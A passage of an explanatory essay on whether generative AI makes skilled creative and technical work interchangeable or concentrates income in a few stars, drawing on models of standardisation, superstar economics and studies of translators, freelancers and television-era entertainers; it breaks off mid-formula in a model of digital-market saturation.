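# Will generative AI turn skilled creative and technical work into a commodity, or concentrate its rewards in a few people?

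## How skilled work is priced, and what generative AI changes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. It can make translations, illustrations, songs and computer programs, which people used to need long training or practice to make. Many people first used it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Economists and practitioners disagree about how generative AI affects people who earn a living from these skills. Some expect these workers to become interchangeable and compete on price. Others expect a few stars to take most of the income, as in professional sport. Still others expect the market to split, or think the result will vary by occupation.

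Markets with interchangeable sellers and markets with a few dominant stars both existed long before generative AI. For example, pay depends on price competition in stock photography and on rank in professional tennis.

### Photographs and tennis

A stock photograph is a picture that an agency licenses to any customer who wants it, for a brochure or a web page, for example. Digital cameras gave millions of amateurs usable pictures, and new "microstock" sites began to sell licences to them for as little as $1, according to InformIT's *If We Build It, We Will Come*, a book extract on crowdsourcing. Growing supply has since lowered prices further and led some platforms to give pictures away, according to Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ*. Some customers with large subscription packs now pay only 20 to 30 cents a download, according to Shutterstock's *Why am I still seeing $0.10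 earnings at higher levels?*. The photographer gets a percentage of the price, up to 40 per cent for those with the most downloads, and never less than 10 cents. A photographer at the top level therefore earns 10 cents on a 25-cent sale, the same as a beginner. Photographers at the top level do earn more than beginners on more expensive licences, such as $1.96 on a $4.90 picture.

Tennis prize money rises with every round a player wins. At the 2026 US Open, a player who lost in the first round received $140,000, a losing quarter-finalist $780,000, the runner-up $2.8 million and the champion $5.5 million, according to *US Open prize money 2026* (2026) by the LTA, British tennis's governing body. Winning the final was therefore worth an extra $2.7 million. Over the season, Alexander Zverev earned $18.2 million in prize money and Carlos Alcaraz, who missed four and a half months, earned $12.5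 million (Dickson Jefford, *How much prize money did Alexander Zverev, Jannik Sinner, Carlos Alcaraz*, 2026).

Balliauw, Verlinden and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards a sustainable financial model for professional tennis players* that many people watch tennis, but most of them want to see only the top players. Serving one more television viewer costs next to nothing, so the best players can satisfy nearly all of that demand. This is the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen set out in 1981. Small differences in talent or popularity become large differences in income because the best can serve many buyers at once. Economists call the result a winner-take-most market, in which a few sellers receive most of the income, though others may be almost as good.

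Earnings fall quickly further down the ranking. ATP (2026), which runs the men's tennis tour, reported that a record 88 players earned more than $1 million on court in 2025, led by Alcaraz at $21.3 million. 10sBalls' *ATP Announces Record $350 Million Player Compensation Package Starting in 2028* (2026) quotes the minimum earnings that the ATP projected in November 2026 for 2028 onwards, and their percentage rise on 2025. These figures imply that the hundredth-highest earner made roughly $790,000 in 2025 and the 250th about $150,000.

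Tennis players pay for their own travel and coaching out of their earnings. The Conversation's *Rich rewards for those at the top in tennis* (2015) put the average cost of a year's competition at about $160,000 and found that only some 160 men and 150 women earned enough prize money to cover their costs in 2013. According to Balliauw and colleagues, players start to have trouble breaking even below rank 250, while Sohoubah (2026), in *Beyond the Baseline*, cites research that puts the break-even point at about rank 150 once a player's lifetime investment counts as a cost. Taro Daniel, a player outside the top 100, earned $180,000 in the first half of 2025, and taxes, travel and coaching took nearly all of it, according to VnExpress' *The struggles of tennis players outside world's top 100*.

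Tennis organisers decide how steep the prize scale is and can flatten it, but nobody sets the scale for novelists, app developers or most other skilled workers. The ATP's plan raises the floor for the 250th earner by 67 per cent and for the hundredth by 39 per cent.

### What fixes a skilled worker's pay

Skill alone explains neither the 10 cents nor the $18 million. An invented example shows what else matters. A shop owner needs a logo. A good designer would make her one worth $2,000 to the business. A second designer would make one worth $1,800 and charges $600, which would leave her $1,200 better off. She will pay the good designer at most $800, because above that price the second designer is the better deal. The good designer won't take less than $500, because he could earn that on another job in the same time. The fee lands somewhere between $500 and $800, depending on how well each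 of them bargains. It is far below the $2,000 the logo is worth to her, mainly because of the quality and price of the nearest replacement.

An outside option is what a worker or employer could get by walking away from a deal. The designer's outside option is the $500 job, and the shop owner's is the rival designer. Suppose a $50 AI tool lets the owner make a logo worth $1,700 herself. Walking away now leaves her $1,650 better off, so the most she will pay the good designer drops to $350. His logo is as good as before and still the best on offer, but he turns the job down because he can earn $500 elsewhere.

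The price the designer can accept also depends on how many buyers he can serve. Leverage is how much output one worker can produce, or how many customers he can serve, with given tools. If the AI tool also lets the designer make three logos in the time one used to take, he can afford to accept $350 for each, provided he finds three clients. A hairdresser has very little leverage, while a tennis champion has an enormous amount because a broadcast carries one match to millions of viewers.

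Commoditisation is a change after which buyers treat workers of different skill as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, give the idea a mathematical form. In their model a job consists of many tasks, and the firm has standardised a share $s$ of them, so that its technology determines the quality of the result whoever does the work. The output of the job is

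$$A = z^{s}\,\omega^{1-s}$$

where $z$ is the quality of the technology and $\omega$ is the worker's know-how. Take $z = 3$ and two workers, one with know-how of 1 and the other with 2. With no tasks standardised, they produce 1 and 2. With half of the tasks standardised they produce 1.73 and 2.45, and with nine-tenths standardised, 2.69 and 2.88. Both now produce more than the better worker did at the start, and her advantage has shrunk from 100 per cent to 7 per cent.

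An employer in that position can replace a worker who leaves with almost anyone. This improves the employer's outside option, so wages can fall while output rises. Fukui and colleagues distinguish this commoditisation from automation because workers still do every task, whereas in automation machines take tasks over. Their examples come from fast food, warehouses and call centres. In one, a survey of retail logistics found that a voice-directed picking system had cut the training of warehouse workers from two or three weeks to two or three days. Whether generative AI does the same to illustrators or programmers is a separate empirical question. The arithmetic also requires the technology to be good enough, since with $z$ below 2, standardising would have lowered the better worker's output.

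### How to measure concentration

The usual measure of a winner-take-most market is the top share, which is the percentage of the market's income that goes to the best-paid 1 or 10 per cent of sellers. Here are three imaginary markets.

| | Market A | Market B | Market C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of illustrators | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Income of the top earner | $400,000 | $1,120,000 | $1,120,000 |
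| Income of each of the next nine | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Income of each of the others | $28,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total income | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Share of the top 1% | 10% | 28% | (half a person) |
| Share of the top 10% | 37% | 55% | 53% |

Between A and B, ninety illustrators lose $8,000 each and the top earner gains the full $720,000. Both top shares jump, as they should. Between B and C, fifty of the worst-paid illustrators leave. The top 10 per cent is now five people instead of ten, so its share falls slightly. A reader who saw only that figure would think the market had become a little more equal.

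The same problem affects real figures. The Conversation reported that the top 50 men, 1 per cent of the 5,000 players it counted, took about 60 per cent of men's prize money in 2013, or $97 million out of $162 million. Balliauw and colleagues note that the International Tennis Federation counted about 9,000 men as professionals, which would make the top 1 per cent 90 men, with an even larger share. Prize money also leaves out sponsorship, which goes mainly to the stars, so total income is more concentrated than these shares suggest. Figures for freelance platforms and app stores depend on similar choices, above all whether to include the many accounts that never sell anything.

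### What generative AI can do in late 2026

The leading systems write fluent articles, reports, advertising copy and fiction, and translate between many languages. They also create and edit photographic or drawn images from a description, and compose complete songs with vocals. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) plan, write, test and correct software, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI output is most dependable where a test can show whether it is right, as is often possible with code. Where success is a matter of taste, or of knowing what a particular client needs, more still depends on the person who gives the instructions and judges the results.

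These abilities have two effects, and much of the disagreement comes from looking at only one of them. People who already know a trade gain leverage, meaning they get more done. For example, a programmer can direct several agents at once, and an illustrator can try twenty compositions in a morning. People who don't know the trade can now produce something acceptable, as the shop owner did with her logo, and each person who does so could replace somebody's paid work.

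Generative AI may cause levelling, in which it raises weaker workers' output more than stronger workers' and so narrows the gap between them. This is different from commoditisation, in which buyers treat workers as interchangeable. Buyers can still pay extra for a known name after output has levelled. They can also treat very unequal workers as interchangeable because they cannot tell them apart before hiring.

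To find where these effects are likely, researchers usually start with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up greatly. Most use the scores that Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024, which count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A high score doesn't show whether the tool will help the worker or help the client do without the worker.

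### How a difference-in-differences study works

Suppose freelance writers on a platform averaged 20 contracts a year before ChatGPT and 14 after. AI may have caused the whole drop, but clients may also have been cutting back on everything. A difference-in-differences study accounts for this by adding a comparison group that ChatGPT barely affects, such as photographers who work on location. If the photographers went from 20 contracts to 18 over the same period, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is the writers' loss of six contracts minus the photographers' loss of two, or a loss of four.

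The estimate depends on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, writers would have followed the same path as photographers. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the two groups moved in parallel before the dividing date, normally the end of November 2022. Parallel trends beforehand make the assumption more believable but don't prove it, since something else could have affected only writers that winter. ChatGPT can also affect photographers indirectly. If out-of-work writers take up photography, photographers lose contracts too, and the estimate comes out too small.

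A November 2022 cut-off is too late for some occupations. Several image generators opened to the public that summer, so for illustrators the "before" period includes some months of AI competition. A study whose data stop in 2023 measures the effect of that year's tools, which were much weaker than today's.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

The question of whether AI commoditises skilled work or concentrates its rewards is about three quantities that need not move together: the level of pay, the spread of pay between workers, and the number of people who can make a living.

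When computers take over routine tasks, an occupation's pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations whose routine tasks were computerised between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost mostly their simpler tasks, leaving problem-solving that takes training. Their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, leaving counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

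Autor and Thompson argue that pay depends on how scarce the remaining expertise is. When the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it and those who stay earn more, while easier remaining work lets more people in. They accept that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer. Either way, two occupations with similar exposure to the same technology went in opposite directions, and in neither did pay and employment rise together.

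Average pay can mislead even when nobody's pay has changed. In the imaginary markets above, illustrators earn an average of $40,000 in Market B and $60,000 in Market C. The average is higher in C only because the fifty illustrators who left were earning $20,000 each.

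## The case that skilled work becomes a commodity

Translators used to write television subtitles from scratch. Many of the agencies that pass this work from clients to freelancers have stopped paying for that, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. They run the dialogue through machine translation or an AI tool and pay freelancers to correct the result, which is called machine translation post-editing. The agencies expect this to be much faster than translating, so they have cut their rates.

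Anyone who expects skilled work to become a commodity would expect other trades to follow. The reasoning is older than AI. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a pin factory multiplied its output by dividing the work into eighteen simple operations. Karl Marx wrote in 1849 that this division turns a worker's labour into "a labour that anyone can perform", so more people compete for the work. The model by Fukui and colleagues combines both observations.

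### How pay can fall while output rises

The main variable in the model is $s$, the share of a job's tasks that the firm has standardised. For example, a café raises $s$ when it stops relying on baristas to make coffee by hand and buys an espresso machine that makes much the same coffee whoever presses the button. A subtitling agency raises $s$ when it uses an AI tool to write the plain lines and leaves only jokes and idioms to the translator's judgement.

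A firm with a job to fill needs time to find applicants, and it learns how well each one suits the job only when they meet. It can then hire the applicant or wait for a better one, and waiting makes sense when know-how matters a lot. As the firm standardises more tasks, a better applicant adds less, so the firm lowers its hiring standard and fills the job sooner. If the worker later leaves, the job remains, because the firm has already bought the machine or built the outlet that needs staffing. Almost anyone can soon fill the empty job, so it is worth more to the firm than before.

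The value of an empty job is the employer's outside option. The wage condition in the model rearranges to

$$w = \eta\,(A - V) + (1-\eta)\,U$$

where $w$ is the firm's average wage, $A$ is its average output per worker, $V$ is what an empty job is worth to the firm per year, and $U$ is what being unemployed and free to look for another job is worth to a worker per year. On average the firm would pay at most $A - V$, and a worker would accept no less than $U$. The number $\eta$ fixes where between these limits the wage falls, and Fukui and colleagues set it at one half.

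In an invented example, a worker produces $100,000 a year, an empty job is worth $20,000 to the firm, and unemployment is worth $40,000 to the worker. The firm would pay at most $80,000 and the worker would accept no less than $40,000, so they settle halfway, at $60,000. The firm then standardises more tasks, which raises output to $125,000 and the value of an empty job to $55,000. The most it would pay is now $70,000, and the wage falls to $55,000. Output has risen by 25 per cent and pay has fallen by about 8 per cent, because the value of an empty job rose by $35,000 and output by only $25,000. If the value of an empty job had risen by $15,000 instead, the wage would have risen to $65,000.

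Fukui and colleagues prove that wages fall in this way at firms with very good technology, once $s$ is high enough. They also prove that better technology raises wages if $s$ stays the same, because an unfilled job then means more lost output, so the firm offers more to fill it quickly. A new AI system usually covers more tasks and does the old ones better, so it pushes wages both down and up.

Workers can benefit from standardisation elsewhere, too. If all firms are alike and standardise equally, workers keep the same share of output. McDonald's can threaten to replace an employee, but the employee can just as easily get a job at Burger King. Workers' share is likely to fall when the most productive firms standardise more than the rest.

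### Large employers since 1980

Fukui and colleagues tested how much of recent American history the model could reproduce. They chose its parameters to match firm sizes and the higher pay at large firms in the early 1980s, and assumed that every firm had standardised half of its tasks. Then they let firms pay to standardise more, and set the cost so that the share of employment at firms with 10,000 or more employees rose by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023.

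| Firms with 10,000 or more employees | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks standardised | rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 |
| Output per worker | rises by more than 25% |
| Wages | fall by about 8% |
| Cost of hiring a worker | falls by nearly 40% |
| Pay premium over the smallest firms | falls from more than 50% to about 30% |

Smaller firms hardly standardised further, and their wages rose slightly. In American data, the wage premium at the largest firms fell from almost 60 per cent in the 1980s to about 20 per cent in the 2010s, and the model reproduces roughly half of that drop. If large firms had grown only by becoming more productive, they would have had to keep raising pay to attract staff, and the premium would have risen.

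Some outside evidence supports the claim about hiring costs. In surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much per hire as firms with fewer than 100. The surveys covered only members who chose to answer. They compare large and small firms at a single point in time, so they cannot show that hiring became cheaper as firms standardised.

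At a conference in May 2026, the economist Seula Kim noted that better working conditions or closer monitoring might also have shrunk the premium, and asked for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more over time (Kim 2026, *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*). Standardised jobs may also lose workers faster, a cost the model leaves out because its workers never quit for a better job.

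In the model by Fukui and colleagues, standardisation raises output and lowers pay only if a job outlasts the worker who holds it, so that the employer can wait for a replacement. In an appendix, they let empty jobs disappear at once. Standardisation then lowers output per worker proportionally more than wages, so workers' share of output rises.

### What carries over to generative AI

Fukui and colleagues' account of how replaceability weakens workers' bargaining position also applies to translators, though the model covers technical change in general and its figures for American megafirms can't be used to forecast translators' pay. A subtitling agency has a steady flow of episodes to subtitle, whoever does the work, much like a job that outlasts its holder. Once an AI tool has written the draft, the agency can send it to any competent post-editor, so a translator who holds out for the old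 rate has little leverage.

A restaurant owner who needs one menu translated has no position to refill. She can turn the translator down because a chatbot will translate the menu. This automation lowers what the translator can charge without making translators interchangeable. Fukui and colleagues expect some automation and some interchangeability among workers in many workplaces.

Subtitlers don't necessarily earn less at the agencies' lower rates. Suppose a translator used to finish one episode a day for $200 and now post-edits two a day for $100 each. She earns the same if she can find twice as many episodes. The case for commoditisation is that she can't find that many, because post-editing takes less skill than translating and more people compete for each episode.

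Translators in particular appear to be losing work. Employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly, and forecasters expect it to fall further, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an early study that compared freelance translators with web developers between May 2022 and October 2023 and found that ChatGPT tended to replace language work and help technical work.

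Commoditisation could also reinforce itself. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI lose skill while the market value of their skill is falling. Under pressure to earn, they put off the in-depth learning that might restore the value of their skill, and the less they know, the less clients will pay. This is an argument about a risk, and testing it would take years of data on the same freelancers.

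### Tools that let other people do the work

Acemoglu and colleagues start from the premise that expertise is valuable when it is scarce and needed for work worth paying for. American school crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, though both jobs involve preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while an air traffic controller needs years of college-level study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

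They then sort new technology into five kinds by its effect on expertise. Most of their examples come from the work of electricians.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear: workers get more done, but extra output can lower the price |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Unclear: the machine improves, but extra output can lower the price |
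| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks need skilled installers | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises for newcomers and often falls for those already doing the work |

Before the pulse oximeter, one person drew a patient's blood, another analysed it in a laboratory, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. A medical technician can now measure blood oxygen alone. That makes the technician more useful and makes the skills of everyone who used to be involved somewhat less scarce, and so less valuable. Doctors can make up the loss by spending the time they save on harder diagnoses, but workers with no harder task to move to face more competition.

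Expertise-levelling differs from levelling, which several experiments have found when people in the same job use AI, because it concerns who can do a task at all. An AI tool that helps a bilingual student produce acceptable subtitles is expertise-levelling even if it helps experienced translators just as much.

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber, for example, removed the need for drivers to know a city's streets or hold a costly taxi licence. Between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 per cent, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. Passengers and new drivers gained, but existing drivers lost. Handloom weavers fared worse when textile factories opened. Their earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and the mills mostly hired children and unmarried women for the simpler work. Output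 per worker rose enormously, but the new jobs needed no scarce skill.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't think AI has to turn skilled work into a commodity. They describe AI tools that extend what electricians or teachers can do, and argue that companies invest too little in them. One reason they give strengthens the commodity case. If workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a firm depends on their knowledge, managers can gain from technology that makes those workers replaceable, even if it lowers total output.

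### Where the new competitors come from

Skilled workers face new competition from clients who use AI to make their own logos or translate their own menus, and from other workers who could do the same jobs with AI's help. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) estimate how many of these other workers there could be. They had a language model rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations, with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of tasks rated as needing high expertise, the second-highest of five grades, fell from 30 per cent to 8.4 per cent. They then converted the ratings into months of training, removed tasks that AI could almost fully automate, and counted the workers who would meet the new requirement. For the average occupation, the pool of qualified people grew by a number equal to 11 per cent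 of the entire workforce.

Occupations with similar AI exposure can differ greatly on this measure. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have similar shares of automatable tasks. The pool for teaching assistants grew by close to 30 per cent of the workforce, partly because AI took over expert tasks such as grading. The pool for aerospace engineers barely changed, because AI took over their paperwork and left the harder tasks, which few people are close to qualifying for.

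Hosseini and Lichtinger then let these newcomers compete in a model of the whole labour market. Pay in upper-middle occupations lost some of its scarcity premium, as the commodity case predicts. Pay at the very top rose sharply, because workers there became more productive and few others could qualify. On balance, pay became more unequal between occupations, since the entry of new workers offset only part of the gains from productivity. The ratings behind these results came from a language model, and Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that the ratings are hard to validate.

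People in neighbouring trades are the most likely to cross over into skilled work. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at IG, a large British financial technology company, by having participants plan and write an article for its website (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026, *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*). Some were web analysts, who regularly write such articles. Others were marketing specialists, who seldom do, or data scientists and software developers, whose work has nothing to do with writing. Without AI, the web analysts planned better articles than anyone else. With AI, everyone's plans were about equally good. AI also brought the marketing specialists' finished articles up to the web analysts' standard, but the data scientists and developers still wrote worse ones.

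Freelancers had already begun to move between fields. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied one large freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the fields where ChatGPT was most capable, jobs fell by more than the number of freelancers seeking them, so each job drew more bids. ChatGPT also helped freelancers from other fields take up programming, and most of those who switched were already highly rated or well paid. The new competition for programmers therefore came mainly from strong workers in other fields, at least with the tools of 2023.

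Competition can also come from countries where pay is lower. The designer in the logo example refused anything under $500 because he could earn that elsewhere. An equally good designer in Dhaka might accept $100, and AI can help her write to clients in fluent English. But freelancers like her have reason to worry too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who use generative AI. There are too few jobs from clients in wealthier countries for all the freelancers who want them, and clients can use the same tools to do the work themselves. The paper calls the pattern in the freelancers' accounts the "adoption bind". Interviews with 30 people can't show how far prices have moved, but they suggest that the tools that help low-cost freelancers compete also put their work at risk.

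### Do buyers accept the standard product?

All of this matters only if buyers will accept work that AI has made more uniform, and some publishers will. Harlequin's French division, which publishes romance novels, stopped using many of its in-house translators in January 2026 and turned to AI tools with freelance post-editors, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate books. Publishers made these decisions about their own costs, so they don't show whether readers noticed or minded. Harlequin also still pays people to correct the text.

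Those who expect commoditisation can reply that agencies and publishers, rather than readers, usually choose the translator. A viewer picks a television series and takes whatever subtitles come with it. Agencies and publishers will accept slightly worse work if they save more than they lose in sales.

They can also reply that a buyer may prefer human work and still pay less for it. The shop owner's AI logo was worth $300 less to her than the good designer's, yet it cut the most she would pay him from $800 to $350. This reply is right about the level of pay, but it doesn't establish commoditisation in the strict sense, which would make the designers interchangeable. The second designer's logo was worth $1,800 to her, so with the AI tool available she would pay him at most $150. She would still pay $200 more for the better designer, as she would have before.

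Designers will become interchangeable only if AI also makes their finished work more alike, or if buyers cannot tell who is better before hiring. Economists have begun to look for this in hiring data from the freelance platform Upwork.

### Tasks the tools do badly

In the model, a firm's technology is also equally good at every task it covers, but generative AI is better at some tasks than others. Candelon and Bojinov report that the data scientists and developers at IG often made the AI's drafts worse. They had the same tools as everyone else but couldn't judge what the tools produced. They cut the persuasive language, made the articles too short for search engines and deleted the lines that asked readers to act. One admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

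How much one weak task matters depends on how tasks combine. With technology of quality 3 covering nine-tenths of a job, a worker with twice the know-how of her colleague was only 7 per cent more productive. That result assumes that good work on some tasks makes up for poor work on others. If a job is instead only as good as its worst task, the weaker worker produces 1 and the stronger worker 2, however much the technology improves, so the stronger worker's advantage is still 100 per cent. Translating a contract is close to this, because one wrong clause can make the whole document useless, whereas subtitles for a soap opera can still be usable with several clumsy lines.

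One answer to this objection is that AI tools keep improving. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found to shift, and the experiment used tools from 2025 or earlier. Another is that employers can standardise only the tasks AI does well, and pay will still fall if those were the tasks that took years to learn.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), wages fell where AI could do the specialised parts of a job and rose where it could do the routine parts. Junior software engineers are among the workers who lost specialised tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise the result more cautiously, saying that advertised wages rose where the remaining work became more expert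 and did not rise where it became less expert.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) suggests that AI more often takes over a job's specialised tasks than its basic ones. PwC classes 52 per cent of advertised jobs as ones where AI does the complex work, and says these are falling behind. In another 22 per cent, AI does the basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people, and these jobs are thriving. But jobs can fall behind others without their pay falling, so these figures support the commodity case less strongly than the finding on wages.

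## The case that a few people will take most of the income

Skilled work becomes a commodity only where buyers will accept the next-best worker. Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) explains how a few people can take most of the income where buyers won't. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis summarizes the two conditions his argument needs. The first is that a worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one. Hearing several mediocre singers, Rosen wrote, does "not add up to a single outstanding performance". The second is that one performer can serve a whole market at little extra cost, as the tenor Enrico Caruso could once people owned phonographs.

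### Why income rises faster than talent

Suppose Ann and Ben are comedians who each play to 300 people a night in their own towns. A seat at Ben's show is worth $20 to each spectator and a seat at Ann's is worth $22. If they charge that much, Ben earns $6,000 a night and Ann $6,600, so Ann earns 10 per cent more for being 10 per cent better. Then television lets everyone watch either of them at home. Ben can cut his price almost to nothing, because an extra viewer costs him nothing, but Ann can still charge just under $2 and everyone will choose her. Although she is still only 10 per cent better, with a million viewers she earns about $2 million and he earns nothing.

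Ann's new income is her advantage over Ben multiplied by her audience. If only the original 600 spectators watched, she would earn $1,200, far less than before. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), a survey of the field, describes a 1998 proof by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot that free copying need not raise the best performer's income, because rivals who are nearly as good can undercut her. Ann gets rich only if her audience is enormous, or if something other than quality stops viewers from switching to Ben.

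Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, works with a version of the model in which theatres differ in size and the best performer gets the biggest one. Pay then depends on rank:

$$w = \frac{a}{a+b}\,\pi\,p^{-(a+b)/\varphi}$$

Here $p$ is the performer's rank as a fraction of everyone in the trade, so 0.01 marks the edge of the top 1 per cent. Towards the top, talent grows as $p^{-a}$ and theatre size as $p^{-b}$. The price of entertainment is $\pi$, and $\varphi$ measures how hard it is to serve a large audience. If $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.4$ and $\varphi = 1$, a performer at the edge of the top 1 per cent is 26 per cent more talented than one at the edge of the top 10 per cent and earns 3.2 times as much. If a new technology halves $\varphi$, the talent gap is still 26 per cent, but the better performer earns 10 times as much as the other.

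### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Adler doubts that stars need to be better than their rivals. In the account he first published in 1985, people enjoy an artist more the more they know about her. They learn by listening to her, reading about her and talking to friends, and it is easier to find articles and friends to talk to if she is already popular. If several singers are equally good, listeners choose among them at random at first. One singer happens to draw a few more listeners, some of the others' listeners switch to her, and her small lead grows into stardom. A rival can't win them back by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give a listener anyone to talk to, which would explain why nobody undercuts Ann.

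Adler cites a study by Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours of the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where the organisers draw lots for the order in which the pianists play. The order affects who does well, and pianists who do well go on to better careers. Part of their later success therefore comes from luck, though all of them had to be very good to enter. Sales figures are less useful for choosing between Rosen's and Adler's explanations. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox found that record sales fit a snowballing process, but the economist Günther Schulze replied that buyers who chose on talent could produce the same pattern.

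Rosen's and Adler's accounts differ on what would happen if AI narrowed the gap in quality between performers. Suppose an AI tool helps Ben write better jokes, so that his show is worth $21.80 to a viewer while Ann's is still worth $22. Ann's income falls from $2 million to $200,000 in Rosen's market, but it need not fall in Adler's, because she didn't keep her audience through quality.

### What television did to entertainers

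Economists discussed superstars for decades without a good test of whether a technology creates them. Koenig used the arrival of American television as a test. Early stations mostly had to film live and close to their own antenna, so a new station gave local performers an audience at least ten times larger than a theatre did. The government decided the order in which places got stations using fixed characteristics such as population, so a station's arrival was unlikely to depend on whether local entertainers were about to prosper anyway.

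Koenig used a difference-in-differences design to compare 722 local labour markets in the censuses from 1940 to 1970. He measured where the pay of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers ranked among that of all American workers.

| Position among all American earners | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Doubles, from about 4% of entertainers to about 8% |
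| 95th to 99th percentile | Rises by about half, though the data can't rule out no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rises slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Falls |
| Bottom quarter | Rises |

The number of entertainers also fell by about 13 per cent in areas that could receive a signal, including those without a station. The true loss could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

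Three checks suggest that local television stations, rather than something else, raised entertainers' top incomes. First, in 1948 the regulator found a mistake in its calculations of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. In the places that had been next in line for a station, the share of entertainers in the top 1 per cent did not change. Second, stations had no effect on the top incomes of doctors, engineers and managers in the same areas. Third, after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centres and the local effect disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, tried and failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

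The doubling reflects a less dramatic change in pay. Koenig earlier estimated, on the LSE USAPP blog (2020), that a local television station raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by around 17 per cent. The census cuts off the highest incomes, so Koenig couldn't measure how concentrated income became among the biggest stars. About 60 per cent of the people who later became television stars were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940. This fits Rosen's theory if they were the most talented, and Adler's if they were already the best known.

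### Too many contestants

Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society* that this pattern had spread well beyond entertainment. An employer can often replace one fast packer with two slow ones, but two average surgeons or chief executives are a poor substitute for a gifted one, according to their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*. In their 2013 article *Winner-Take-All Markets*, they argue that information technology gives people in top positions more leverage and leaves less room for others to find a well-paid niche.

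Frank and Cook worry mainly about waste. Suppose a publisher pays $1 million for the best novel of the year and nothing for the others, and writing one means giving up a year's salary of $40,000. If everyone has the same chance, people will enter until there are 25 of them, because each then wins $40,000 on average. Together they have given up $1 million in salary to win $1 million. Ten entrants would have given up only $400,000 and might have produced a winner almost as good. Frank and Cook therefore favour limits on such contests, such as steroid bans for athletes and progressive income tax.

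People may enter even more often than this arithmetic implies. *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* reports experiments in which more people joined a winner-take-all game than a game with the same expected payoff, because they gave too much weight to a small chance of a big prize. But in a 1996 review of Frank and Cook's book, Rosen argued that artists and athletes learn their odds quickly and leave if the odds are poor.

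Now suppose AI cuts the work of writing a novel from a year to a month. Each attempt costs about $3,300 in lost salary, so 300 people enter instead of 25. Together they still give up $1 million in salary, and each one's chance of winning falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 300.

### How AI could create superstars

Television let one performance reach far more people. Generative AI does little to extend the reach of novels, songs and apps, because publishers could already copy them for millions of people at almost no extra cost. AI may have a larger effect on work done for one client at a time. A leading architect who directs several AI agents can accept clients she used to turn away, and the less skilled architects who would have served those clients lose the work.

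For work that anyone can copy, the argument rests on limited attention. In the 1970s Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". If AI makes apps or songs cheap to produce, their number can grow tenfold, but people won't have ten times as many hours to spend on them.

Armin Catovic, a data and AI director at the Stockholm company Funnel, has turned this idea into a model in Catovic (2026), *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*. In the simplest version, all products are equally good. Consumers have a total amount of attention $A$, and $B$ builders each offer one product. Each builder then gets

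$$s = \frac{A}{B+z}$$

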